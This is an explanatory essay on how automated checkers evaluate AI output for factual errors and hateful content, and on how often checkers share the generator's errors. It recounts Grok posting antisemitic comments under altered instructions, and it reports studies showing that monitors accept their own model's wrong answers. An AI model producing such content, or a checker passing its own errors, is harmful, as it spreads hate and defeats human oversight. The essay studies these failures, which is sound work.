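Two postgraduates spent around ten hours checking by hand the roughly 120 claims in ten research answers. They agreed on whether the source supported each claim 92.5% of the time. Fan and colleagues' checker matched their consensus on 87.9% of the claims, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. In a sample this small, its lead over the OpenAI model is only about four claims, but it cost a third as much to run. In a separate review of 100 legal claims, a human annotator agreed with the checker's verdicts on support 86% of the time.

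These are good results for an automatic checker, but disagreement on one claim in eight is large compared with a hallucination rate of 30%. If most of the mistakes went in the same direction, the true rate could be several percentage points higher or lower than measured.

Some of the disagreement is about standards rather than facts. One answer credited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck with the advice to ask struggling students guiding questions, and gave examples from physics. The checker rejected the claim because the examples were not in the book. The OpenAI model and the human annotators accepted it as a fair paraphrase. The postgraduates also disagreed with each other about standards, since one of them wanted the claim's own terms to appear in the source. FActScore's assumption that support is beyond dispute does not hold for texts like these.

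### Claims that the checker never sees

Extraction worked well in the same trial. The checker found every claim that the postgraduates had found, plus seven valid ones that one or both of them had missed. It extracted only one claim that it should have left out. But it was designed to extract only claims that come with a citation, so it would not count a falsehood that a model stated without citing anything.

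Making claims stand alone caused more trouble, which is why Fan and colleagues judge each programming answer as a whole. A program may define a function in one line and use it in the next. If a checker takes the second line alone and searches the web for the function, it finds nothing and reports a hallucination. The same can happen in prose when a sentence's meaning depends on an earlier one, as with Clara Venn's "second".

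Claims can also depend on an earlier error. If a biography wrongly says that an actor appeared in a film and then describes the film's success, the second claim may be true of the film but doesn't belong in the biography. FActScore's annotators labeled such claims "irrelevant". A checker without that label would give the model credit for them.

### Pages that are wrong, and pages that are silent

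Even a good source contains mistakes. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article in which a table correctly credited a film director with one award for a debut film, but the text mentioned several awards and cited a news story that did not support that claim. A checker's verdict would depend on which passage it retrieved.

Consulting more pages helps only if their errors are independent. Suppose one page in ten gives the wrong year for an event. If three writers each looked up the year separately, all three would be wrong about once in a thousand cases. If two of them copied from the first, all three would be wrong once in ten. The checker would see three pages that agree either way, and it could tell the difference only by tracing where each page got its information. Neither SAFE's procedure nor HalluHard's includes this step.

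One partial remedy is to search reliable sources first. Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, built a system around a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The system searches specialist archives before the open web, filters out irrelevant documents, writes a new answer from the rest, and checks that answer claim by claim. If it finds no support anywhere, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

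In a test on 650 questions, another model compared the system's answers with Llama's unaided ones. The system's answers won 83.7% of the time on questions about who held a post in a given period, and 78.0% on numerical facts about the world. The system did badly when the question contained a false assumption, which it tended to treat as true, so checking an answer's claims does not help much unless the question's claims are checked too.

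Often the search finds nothing either way. When Min and colleagues looked at 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, 7 were about something that was missing from Wikipedia but would probably have been there if true. One of these claims was that a Korean actor had given money to charity. Wikipedia's silence is very weak evidence against a private donation, though it would be decent evidence against a leading role in a famous film. The annotators had mislabeled three more of the claims, typically because they had missed information outside the person's own article. One man's work for a newspaper, for example, appeared only in the article about the newspaper.

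A checker that can answer only "supported" or "not supported" has to give the donation the same verdict as a wrong date. Three verdicts (supported, contradicted and not found) would be more informative. HalluHard's checker sets aside claims when a technical fault, such as a blocked page, prevents it from reading the source. But when it found a court decision and could not confirm the volume and page where the decision was published, it marked the correct citation as wrong.

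### Real sources that do not say it

A citation to a real source is harder to check than an invented one, because the checker has to read and understand the source. One model in HalluHard cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA's designers in fact required answers that do not change over time, but somebody who checked only the reference would have passed the claim, because the paper exists and the citation was accurate.

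Relying on snippets can also lead a checker to reject a correct claim. SAFE rejected one about particle physics because the search results showed only a general description of the review article that the model had cited. The newer checker opened the article and found the supporting passage. Such missing context explained half of the cases in which the newer checker judged support correctly and SAFE did not. Most of the others were due to differences in how strictly the two checkers read the wording.

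### What retrieval changes and what it leaves

In Min and colleagues' data, ChatGPT judged the same biographies both from memory and from documents, so only the evidence differed. The table gives the share of claims it accepted in each case, next to the human score.

| Who wrote the biographies | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 82.1% | 47.6% | 42.5% |
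| ChatGPT | 90.1% | 65.1% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 74.8% | 72.3% | 71.5% |

When ChatGPT checked claims from memory, it accepted nine tenths of those in its own biographies and ranked its biographies first and PerplexityAI's last. When it was given passages from Wikipedia, it ranked the three chatbots in the same order as the human annotators, and its scores were within seven points of theirs. Retrieval made a very large difference, though the gap is not necessarily all error, because some of the claims ChatGPT accepted from memory may have been true but missing from Wikipedia.

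A model that checks a claim against a document can rely on the text instead of its memory. Small models can learn to do this well. Haque and colleagues cite MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model from 2024 that matched GPT-4 at 1/400 of the cost.

Checking documents also protects against out-of-date memory, because a model cannot learn about an event from training data collected before it happened. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes an example from August 2026. A small company's AI news filter picked up a real announcement by Anthropic about a standard for controlling laboratory equipment. The company's triage flagged it as a probable hallucination, partly because a detail about a quantum computer's laser sounded made up. Opening the page showed that the announcement was real.

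But the checker still relies on its training when it reads the evidence. In one of PerplexityAI's errors, the text named a baseball player "International League Pitcher of the Year", where Wikipedia had "IL Pitcher of the Week". Catching this error requires recognizing that IL stands for International League and that the award was for a week, not a year. If the checker's training already favors a claim, it may also treat a vague passage as confirmation. ChatGPT's remaining errors were mostly claims it wrongly accepted, which fits this explanation, though careless reading would produce the same pattern.

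Training can also influence the evidence. The model writes the search queries, and the search engine draws on the same web that developers take training text from. A myth that is common enough for a model to learn is likely to be common in the search results too. An encyclopedia or a medical guideline is a better safeguard than more web pages.

A checker can use outside evidence only if it searches for it. To save time, Haque and colleagues' system first asks Llama to answer from memory and score its own claims. If the answer breaks none of the question's conditions and the score reaches a threshold, for example 70, the system gives the answer to the user without searching. It would therefore never check a misconception that Llama scores highly against outside evidence.

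## Biased and hateful text: where it comes from and how models screen for it

Most insults and many stereotypes contain no factual claim to look up, so developers check for them with screening models, which compare a text with a rule about what is acceptable. Screening models learn from much the same web text as the models they screen, and that text is one of the main sources of biased and hateful output.

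### Hateful text in the training data

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often the language models of the time produced toxic text, meaning text rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The researchers cut about 100,000 sentences from the web in half and gave the first halves to five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Perspective API, a widely used tool that Google is now retiring, scored every continuation from 0 to 1, and those scoring 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

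Even harmless openings led the models to produce at least one toxic continuation 44% to 60% of the time. For GPT-2, the figure was 48%. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, about 2.6% of GPT-2's individual continuations would be toxic, since the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would be 1 − 0.974²⁵ ≈ 0.48.

The training data is a likely explanation. By the same measure, about 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text were toxic, and at least 4,000 documents had been shared on WhiteRights, a forum Reddit has banned. Another experiment supports a causal link. When the researchers trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents, the 48% figure fell to 23%. Further training on toxic documents raised it to 77%. Blocking a list of offensive words lowered the figure only from 48% to 43%.

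Perspective, the scoring tool, tended to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. Some of the output it scored as toxic was therefore probably harmless. Gehman and colleagues warned that developers who clean their training data with such a tool may remove text by Black authors.

### Prompts that set the tone

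Hostile text usually stays hostile, so a model's continuation tends to match the tone of its prompt. In Gehman and colleagues' test, toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 82% to 90% of cases. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a later Google model, likewise found that the continuation's toxicity closely followed the prompt's.

Even some harmless prompts led all five models to produce highly toxic text when they ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of". A prompt that casts the model as an angry commenter works in a similar way, because the most likely continuation is what such a person would write.

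A chatbot's input normally begins with instructions from the company that runs it, and those instructions can weaken the restraint the model learned in post-training.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted a series of antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before had accidentally restored a set of outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

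xAI singled out instructions to match the tone of the post that Grok was answering, to reply like a human, and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. The effect is easy to follow. When a user addresses Grok, the software combines the company's instructions with the posts in the conversation. If those posts are antisemitic, an instruction to match their tone makes an antisemitic reply more probable, and an instruction not to fear giving offence weakens the tendency to decline. Musk described the chatbot as "too compliant to user prompts".

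In a statement reproduced on a web page called *groks instructies*, xAI said the fault was independent of the language model itself. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* called this a flimsy excuse, noting that Musk had wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts" and that xAI had published its instructions but little about its training data. The two accounts are compatible. Instructions can make a reply more probable only if the model has learned to produce it, and the same instructions might have made a differently trained model merely rude. Outsiders cannot test this without knowing more about the training.

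While deleting the posts, xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). This suggests xAI previously had no such screen, or one that failed. Even a checker built on the same model might have caught many of the posts, because its prompt would have included a rule against hate speech and no instruction to match anyone's tone.

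### Prejudice that post-training hides

Post-training has made explicit hate speech much rarer in model output. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the company's open model gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output in 99.6% of standard tests for hate and related categories, and in about 90% of harder tests with longer conversations. Stereotypes can still influence how a model evaluates people, even when its output never states them.

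Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found such stereotypes by changing only the dialect of a text. For example, they paired a text in African American English that began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" with one in standard American English that began "I am so happy" and had the same meaning. They asked 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, what the writer was like, without mentioning race in the prompts.

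GPT-2 and two other early models associated African American English with "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the top five adjectives Americans associated with African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. Overall, the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in such surveys. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard English does not explain it.

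The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The models' strongest associations were all positive when the prompt named African Americans, but all negative when only the dialect indicated race. One likely reason is that raters notice and penalise open insults but seldom see two versions of a text that differ only in dialect.

The associations also affected the models' decisions. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor or economist. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English.

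Later work suggests how training could preserve this prejudice. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that African American Language makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training sets, partly because filters remove it. It also cites evidence that reward models, which stand in for human raters during post-training, often score text in the dialect lower. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the people who wrote tweets with the same meaning, either separately or in pairs, and found more bias in the paired ratings. This matters for checkers because many of them pick the better of two answers.

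### How a screening model reaches a verdict

A screening model takes in a rule and a text and returns a label or a score. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small screening model from the French company Mistral. Its input is an instruction that sets the context and how strict to be, a yes-or-no question, and the text. The question might be "Does this message contain hate speech targeting a racial group?"

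The model then computes the probability that the next token is "yes" and the probability that it is "no". The score is

score = p(yes) ÷ (p(yes) + p(no))

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.27 and "no" has 0.63. The score is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.63), or 0.30. The text passes at the standard threshold of 0.5, but a developer who lowers the threshold to 0.25 would flag it.

The wording of the rule matters as much as the threshold. For a newspaper report that quotes a racial slur, a model should answer yes to "Does this text contain a racial slur?" but no to "Does this text promote hatred of a racial group?"

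### From fixed categories to written policies

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, established the practice of training a language model to sort text into a fixed list of harm categories. Llama Guard 3 has 14, including hate. Such models are fast, but a developer who wants a different rule has to retrain them. A fixed list is also a poor fit for some products. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) gives the example of text that is fine in a tool for security researchers but harmful on a mental-health platform.

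OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads a policy each time it runs and reasons about how the policy applies. In OpenAI's own test, which supplied several policies at once, the larger version gave the right label under every policy for 46.3% of the texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from. These scores are lower than the accuracy on individual policies because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. For example, a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, independently, would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

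OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than its policy-reading models. Those models are also slow, so the company uses smaller classifiers to decide which content to send them. Hateful text that the smaller classifiers miss may never reach the policy-reading models.

Models that screen text can also fail to follow the policy they are given. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took texts that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and asked models for a new verdict, which should have been "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, trained specifically to apply written policies, switched in only 36%. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points. These models evidently judge partly by what they learned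 in training, so a developer cannot remove a bias just by rewriting the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found a similar problem in models that screen images.

Newer training methods target this weakness. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model trained on examples that label the same content differently under different rules. Mistral paired each harmful text with one question whose correct answer is "yes" and a closely related one whose correct answer is "no". A threat of arson, for example, promotes violence but may not fit a closely related category.

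### Error rates on real posts

Developers usually report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that break the rule) with recall (the share of rule-breaking texts that the checker flags). On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries, Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* reports an F1 of 84.1% for Shieldstral, 79.8% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model and 51.0% for Llama Guard 4. On an older OpenAI test set, gpt-oss-safeguard scores highest, at 84.0%, and Shieldstral scores 81.4%.

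Results on ordinary social media are much worse. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts under Bluesky's policy, which covers pornography, self-harm and threats as well as intolerance. Only 2.7% broke the policy. The table shows false acceptance and false rejection rates calculated from the published results, and the second column of figures is approximate.

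| Screening system | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 58% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 50% | 6% |
| Llama 4, the general model behind it | 17% | 5% |
| Shieldstral | 4% | 33% |
| The corresponding general Mistral model | 12% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 33% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 42% | 3% |
| Bluesky's own system | 88% | 0% |

The false acceptance rates are based on about 25 harmful posts, so each post changes them by about four percentage points. The difference between Gemini and GPT could easily be due to chance. The false rejection rates are based on nearly a thousand posts and are much more reliable.

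On the random posts, Shieldstral missed almost nothing harmful, but 93% of the posts it flagged were harmless. Its F1 was 0.13 on these posts and 0.91 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful. A false rejection rate of 33% lowers F1 only slightly when most texts are harmful, but only one in 37 of the random posts was, so false alarms far outnumbered correct flags.

The two specialised models also had lower F1 scores than the general models they were compared with. Their makers designed them mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, which may partly explain the lower scores. Adding Bluesky's rationale and specific rules to short definitions of each harm roughly halved how often the general models flagged posts and raised their F1 by up to 25%.

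### Seven verdicts on one sentence

Different screening models often disagree about the same text. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built sentences from a template: "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase, and optionally one of 70 calls for hostility or harm. This gave 958,500 hateful sentences, to which they added about 379,000 positive and neutral ones. (The paper mentions 55 hateful phrases, but its total fits 54.)

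Seven systems scored the sentences: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, four general models, and Perspective API. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's service. For identical sentences about "woke people", it ranged from 0.42 to 0.94, and for those about Christians, from 0.59 to 0.97. The scores were much closer together for sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur, which all scored at least 0.81.

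These gaps somewhat overstate how much the systems disagree about what to remove, because they use their scales differently. Mistral's service flags text that scores above about 0.63 and OpenAI's flags text above about 0.40, so the service with higher scores also has the higher threshold. The systems may also disagree differently on real posts than on artificial sentences.

The systems also score positive sentences differently, in ways that a threshold cannot explain. When sentences like "All [slur] are great people" contained slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores of 0.86 to 1.00, and OpenAI's service gave 0.02 to 0.14. Mistral's service gave more than 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count the Klan sentences as false positives, but many people would want a platform to remove praise of the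 Klan. Their study measures disagreement well but cannot show which system is right. They are now comparing the scores with human judgements, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*.

### Dialect, reclaimed slurs and quotations

Communities sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves with pride or affection. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested nine systems on 300 texts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. About half the texts came from Twitter, and most of the rest came from DynaHate, a research dataset of texts people wrote to fool a hate-speech classifier. At least five members of the relevant community judged each text. About 59% of the texts used the slur in a reclaimed sense.

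Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across all three slurs, it ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, for which only one scored above zero, at 0.04. WildGuard, a screening model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use. It is designed to screen requests to a chatbot, so testing it on isolated texts was unfair, but a platform that used it this way would silence all of this speech.

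Some of the disagreement may arise because the community members had to assume that the author belonged to the group, whereas a model given only the text has to guess whether that is true. The general models in the test, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old now.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and hateful use moved GPT-4o closer to the human labels but moved Llama 3 further away. Telling Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed raised its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64. But its average score fell by 0.06 for hateful texts as well as by 0.13 for reclaimed ones, so some of the improvement came from more lenient scoring of both.

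Quotations raise the same difficulty. A person who recounts an attack may repeat the attacker's words, and someone who argues against a slur may have to mention it. A checker that reacts mainly to the word will flag both. In Chance and Chang's test, the models also had to classify how each text used the slur, choosing from eight categories that included quotation, recollection and counter-speech. Definitions helped most models do this, but one of them, WildChat, used only three of the eight categories when given definitions.

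Clues about the author can also change whether a model labels text as hate speech. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added markers of a speaker's ethnicity to text and found that some labels flipped. The flip rate differed between ethnic groups and was lower for larger models.

### Biases that generator and checker share

A generator and its checker can share these biases. Llama Guard is built on Meta's Llama models and ShieldGemma on Google's Gemma, so a developer who pairs either with a generator from the same family is using two versions of one model. If that model's training text contained little African American English and its reward model scored the dialect low, the generator may write a worse reference letter for a speaker of the dialect, and the checker may not flag the letter. It may also flag a friendly message written in the dialect.

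Checkers from different companies differ a lot, so using several should help to some extent, as it does with factual errors. Fasching and Lelkes's results suggest that a second system would often disagree with the first about an insult to Christians. But nearly all of Chance and Chang's systems did no better than random guessing on the n-word, and a vote among them would not fix that.

Cleaning the training data can make checkers more alike. When Mistral prepared Shieldstral's data, it removed examples whose original label differed from the one another language model gave. This removes many careless labels, but it may also remove cases where human raters noticed something the model could not detect.

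### Whose rule the checker applies

A parish register can settle a disagreement about a birth year, but two people can read the same post and the same policy and still disagree about whether the post is insulting. Majumdar and colleagues examined posts that two models had labeled differently, and two of the researchers independently chose the better label. Their agreement was only fair (kappa = 0.27), and they agreed on 40% of the posts that one model had labeled rude and the other safe.

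One of the posts was a crude sexual insult to Christ and the reader. One model labelled it intolerance because it targeted Christian belief, and the other labelled it rude because of the language. Both labels fit Bluesky's policy.

Outside evidence can help a checker interpret text that may be hateful. A dictionary of slang may explain a term, and the rest of a conversation may show that two friends are joking. But somebody still has to decide how much offence is too much, and a checker learns that decision from its raters. If nine in ten raters don't speak a dialect, a majority vote will usually follow their reading of it, even if many different models learn from the labels. Independent checking therefore requires raters with different views of harm, including members of the groups the text is about. It also helps to keep each rater's label instead of combining them into one, because a post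 that half the raters find hateful needs different treatment from one that they all do.

### Strict and lenient thresholds

The case for a strict threshold is that some errors cost far more than others. Suppose that letting a hateful text through costs *a*, and blocking a harmless one costs *b*. If *p* is the probability that the text is hateful, blocking it is the better choice when

p > b ÷ (a + b)

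If passing hateful text is nine times as bad as blocking harmless text, the checker should block anything with more than a 10% probability of being hateful. This is a reasonable setting for a chatbot's own replies, because blocking a reply does little harm when the generator can write another, while a single antisemitic post from a company's public account can reach millions of people. *GLaM* makes a similar point about writing suggestions, where even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would probably be a serious problem.

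Wrongly flagging text matters more when the checker screens what people write, because a person whose post is removed cannot generate a replacement as a model can. Harmful posts are also rare, yet at Shieldstral's rates in the Bluesky test, a platform with a million posts a day would flag about 340,000 daily, far more than its staff could review.

A strict threshold can also block more harmless posts from some groups than from others. Suppose a checker gives harmless posts an average score of 0.10 if they are in standard English and 0.30 if they are in African American English. A threshold of 0.5 would pass most of both, but a threshold of 0.25 would block most of the harmless posts in African American English while still passing most of those in standard English. The formula assumes that a score of 0.30 means the same probability for every group, and the evidence on dialect is good reason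 to doubt that.

A lenient threshold also does harm, because people targeted by hateful posts may leave a platform that tolerates such posts. Bluesky's own system wrongly flagged none of the random posts, but it missed 88% of the harmful ones. One compromise is to automatically block only posts with high scores and send those with middling scores to human reviewers, though this helps speakers of a dialect only if some reviewers understand it.

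## How far checkers repeat the generator's errors

The third premise in the argument for a checker is that its errors differ enough from the generator's. The objection to this premise depends on the share of this particular generator's wrong answers that the checker passes. Developers often measure the false acceptance rate on errors from other sources, such as other models' errors or true statements that researchers have altered. If the checker tends to make the same errors as the generator, it will pass a larger share of errors in use than it did in the test.

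### What shared errors cost

Let *e* be the share of the generator's answers that are wrong, *m* the checker's false acceptance rate and *r* its false rejection rate. Of all the answers, a share *em* are wrong and pass the check, and a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*) are right and pass it. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

em ÷ (em + (1 − e)(1 − r))

Suppose the generator gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the checker flags 10% of the 900 right answers, leaving 810. If the checker passes 20% of the wrong answers, 20 of the 830 accepted answers are wrong, or 2.4%. If it passes 71% of them, 71 of 881 are wrong, or 8.1%, not much better than the 10% without a checker. If it passes 90% of them, it passes right and wrong answers equally often, and the error rate is again 10%.

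The same formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of wrong answers for each right one. Checking multiplies the odds by *m* ÷ (1 − *r*), which is 0.22 in the first case and 0.79 in the second. The false rejection rate has little effect on this factor. Doubling it to 20% would raise the factor in the first case only from 0.22 to 0.25.

### Six models and their own errors

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured false acceptance directly. They asked six small open models questions about medical images from five datasets, such as which organ a scan shows or which side a finding is on. Each model then judged its own answers in a new conversation, without seeing the correct ones.

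The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average (about 73% according to the averages in the results table). They also accepted about 84% of their right answers, calculated from the same table, so their verdicts did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The models had answered about 41% of the questions correctly. At these rates, about 55% of the accepted answers would still be wrong, compared with 59% of all answers before the check.

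The results so far show only that the models were poor checkers. They don't establish the link between checker and generator that the objection is about, because a lenient checker passes errors from any generator. To test for a link, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge the wrong answers from all six, without identifying which model had written each answer. This gave 122,364 judgements of 20,394 wrong answers. Their statistical model accounted for differences in how lenient the checkers were, how convincing each generator's errors were, and how hard the questions were.

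All six models still accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models, a tendency called own-error dependence. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the checker had written it. Odds ratios make the effect look larger than it is, so it helps to convert them to acceptance rates. If a checker accepts 20% of other models' errors (odds of 0.25), an odds ratio of 2.32 raises the odds to 0.58, or a false acceptance rate of 37%, and a ratio of 8.53 raises the rate to 68%. With the generator from the earlier example, errors would make up 4.3% or 7.8% of accepted answers, compared with the 2.4% estimated from a test on other models' errors.

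The most likely reason is that the model misreads the scan the same way each time, so it accepts its first answer. When the researchers hid the proposed answer and asked the question again, the models corrected only 8% of 1,503 wrong answers. They repeated the original error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 76% of cases and made some other error in the rest.

Seeing the scan again did not help much either. When the researchers replaced each image with the most similar one they could find, the models still accepted 74% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 80% of the right ones. This suggests that the models often accepted wrong answers without relying on details of the original scan, though it doesn't prove that they ignored the image, because some of the replacements may have shown the same finding.

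Such errors become harder to remove if the model's verdict guides its next attempt. Over five rounds of answering and checking, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the checker's approval. A modified check that made the model test one visible detail kept accuracy at its starting level.

The 71% figure should not be applied to chatbots in general. Five models also tested on everyday pictures had false acceptance rates 22 to 34 percentage points lower on those than on medical images. It is more useful to compare how often checkers accept their own errors with how often they accept other models' errors, because all six checkers judged the same wrong answers, so question difficulty was the same for each.

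### Preference for one's own text

Self-preference may also explain own-error dependence. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that language models used as judges recognise their own writing and favour it. Later work, cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), links this preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. A model's own answers tend to be predictable to it because they consist of words to which it gave a high probability.

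Self-preference is easy to overestimate, because a strong model that rates its own answers above a weak model's may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test on questions the judge answered wrongly. The test compares how strongly the judge prefers its own wrong answer with how strongly it prefers a wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the difference as self-preference. Without this comparison, a judge that is merely unreliable on hard questions looks biased towards itself.

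*Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead uses three other models to estimate how good each answer is, and finds that both writing style and post-training data affect the bias. If the three models make the same error as the judge, this method counts the error as good judgement.

Jin and colleagues tested self-preference with 1,200 answers, half right and half wrong. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model accepted its own answers than other models', next to the odds ratios from the larger experiment.

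| Checker | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 4 | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

On average, the models favoured their own wrong answers by 17.6 points and their own right answers by 10.5. The difference of about 7 points is statistically significant for the six models together, but much less certain for any single model, because each had only 100 wrong answers of its own. Gemma 4 accounts for most of the average difference, and two models favoured their own right answers more than their wrong ones.

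The researchers conclude that a general preference for one's own output cannot fully explain own-error dependence. Favouritism may not be needed to explain the results at all. A checker that silently answers the question again would tend to reach the same answer as before, right or wrong, and so would accept its own answers more often. The effect would usually be larger for wrong answers, because right answers agree whichever model writes them, while wrong answers often differ. If this is the main cause, hiding which model wrote the answer or rewriting it in another style will not help much.

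### When two models give the same wrong answer

A checker from another developer avoids self-preference in the strict sense, but it may still share errors with the generator. Consider a checker that answers each question itself and accepts the generator's answer only if the two match. Its false acceptance rate is the product of two shares:

m = (share of the generator's errors on which the checker also errs) × (share of those on which both give the same wrong answer)

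*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the second share using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had 71 models and four options per question. The other leaderboard, from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, had 349 models, and most of its questions had ten options.

When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%. If a checker also answered wrong on half of the Helm questions the generator got wrong, it would choose the same wrong option, and so pass the error, on about 30% of them (0.5 × 0.6).

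The researchers also looked for what predicts agreement on wrong answers. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. For two Helm models from different companies, the fitted equation predicts 60% agreement if both have average accuracy and 74% if both are one standard deviation above average.

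Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

These shared errors distort evaluation when one model judges another. Kim, Garg and colleagues used the answers of each company's most accurate model as the answer key for grading all the other models. These judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared errors as correct. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked right answers as wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

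However, models sometimes agree on an answer marked wrong because it is actually right. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined how 37 models had answered MMLU-Pro, a test with more than 12,000 questions. Every pair of models shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict. But on seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer marked wrong, and in six of these, either the answer key was wrong or the question had more than one right answer. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, and seven questions are too few to explain the overall pattern, but the most striking examples of shared error need checking by hand.

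### A measure of similarity between models

Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore developed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

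Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option when each samples from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy implies, and 1 is the maximum.

Suppose two models answer a set of ten-option questions, each with complete certainty. Each is right on 80% of the questions, and they agree on 75%. If the models were independent, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option on a ninth of that 4%, so expected agreement is about 64.4%. CAPA is therefore (0.75 − 0.644) ÷ (1 − 0.644), or about 0.30.

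The researchers then tested whether similarity affects a judge's verdicts. They had 39 models answer questions from MMLU-Pro twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges marked the free-form answers as right or wrong from their own knowledge.

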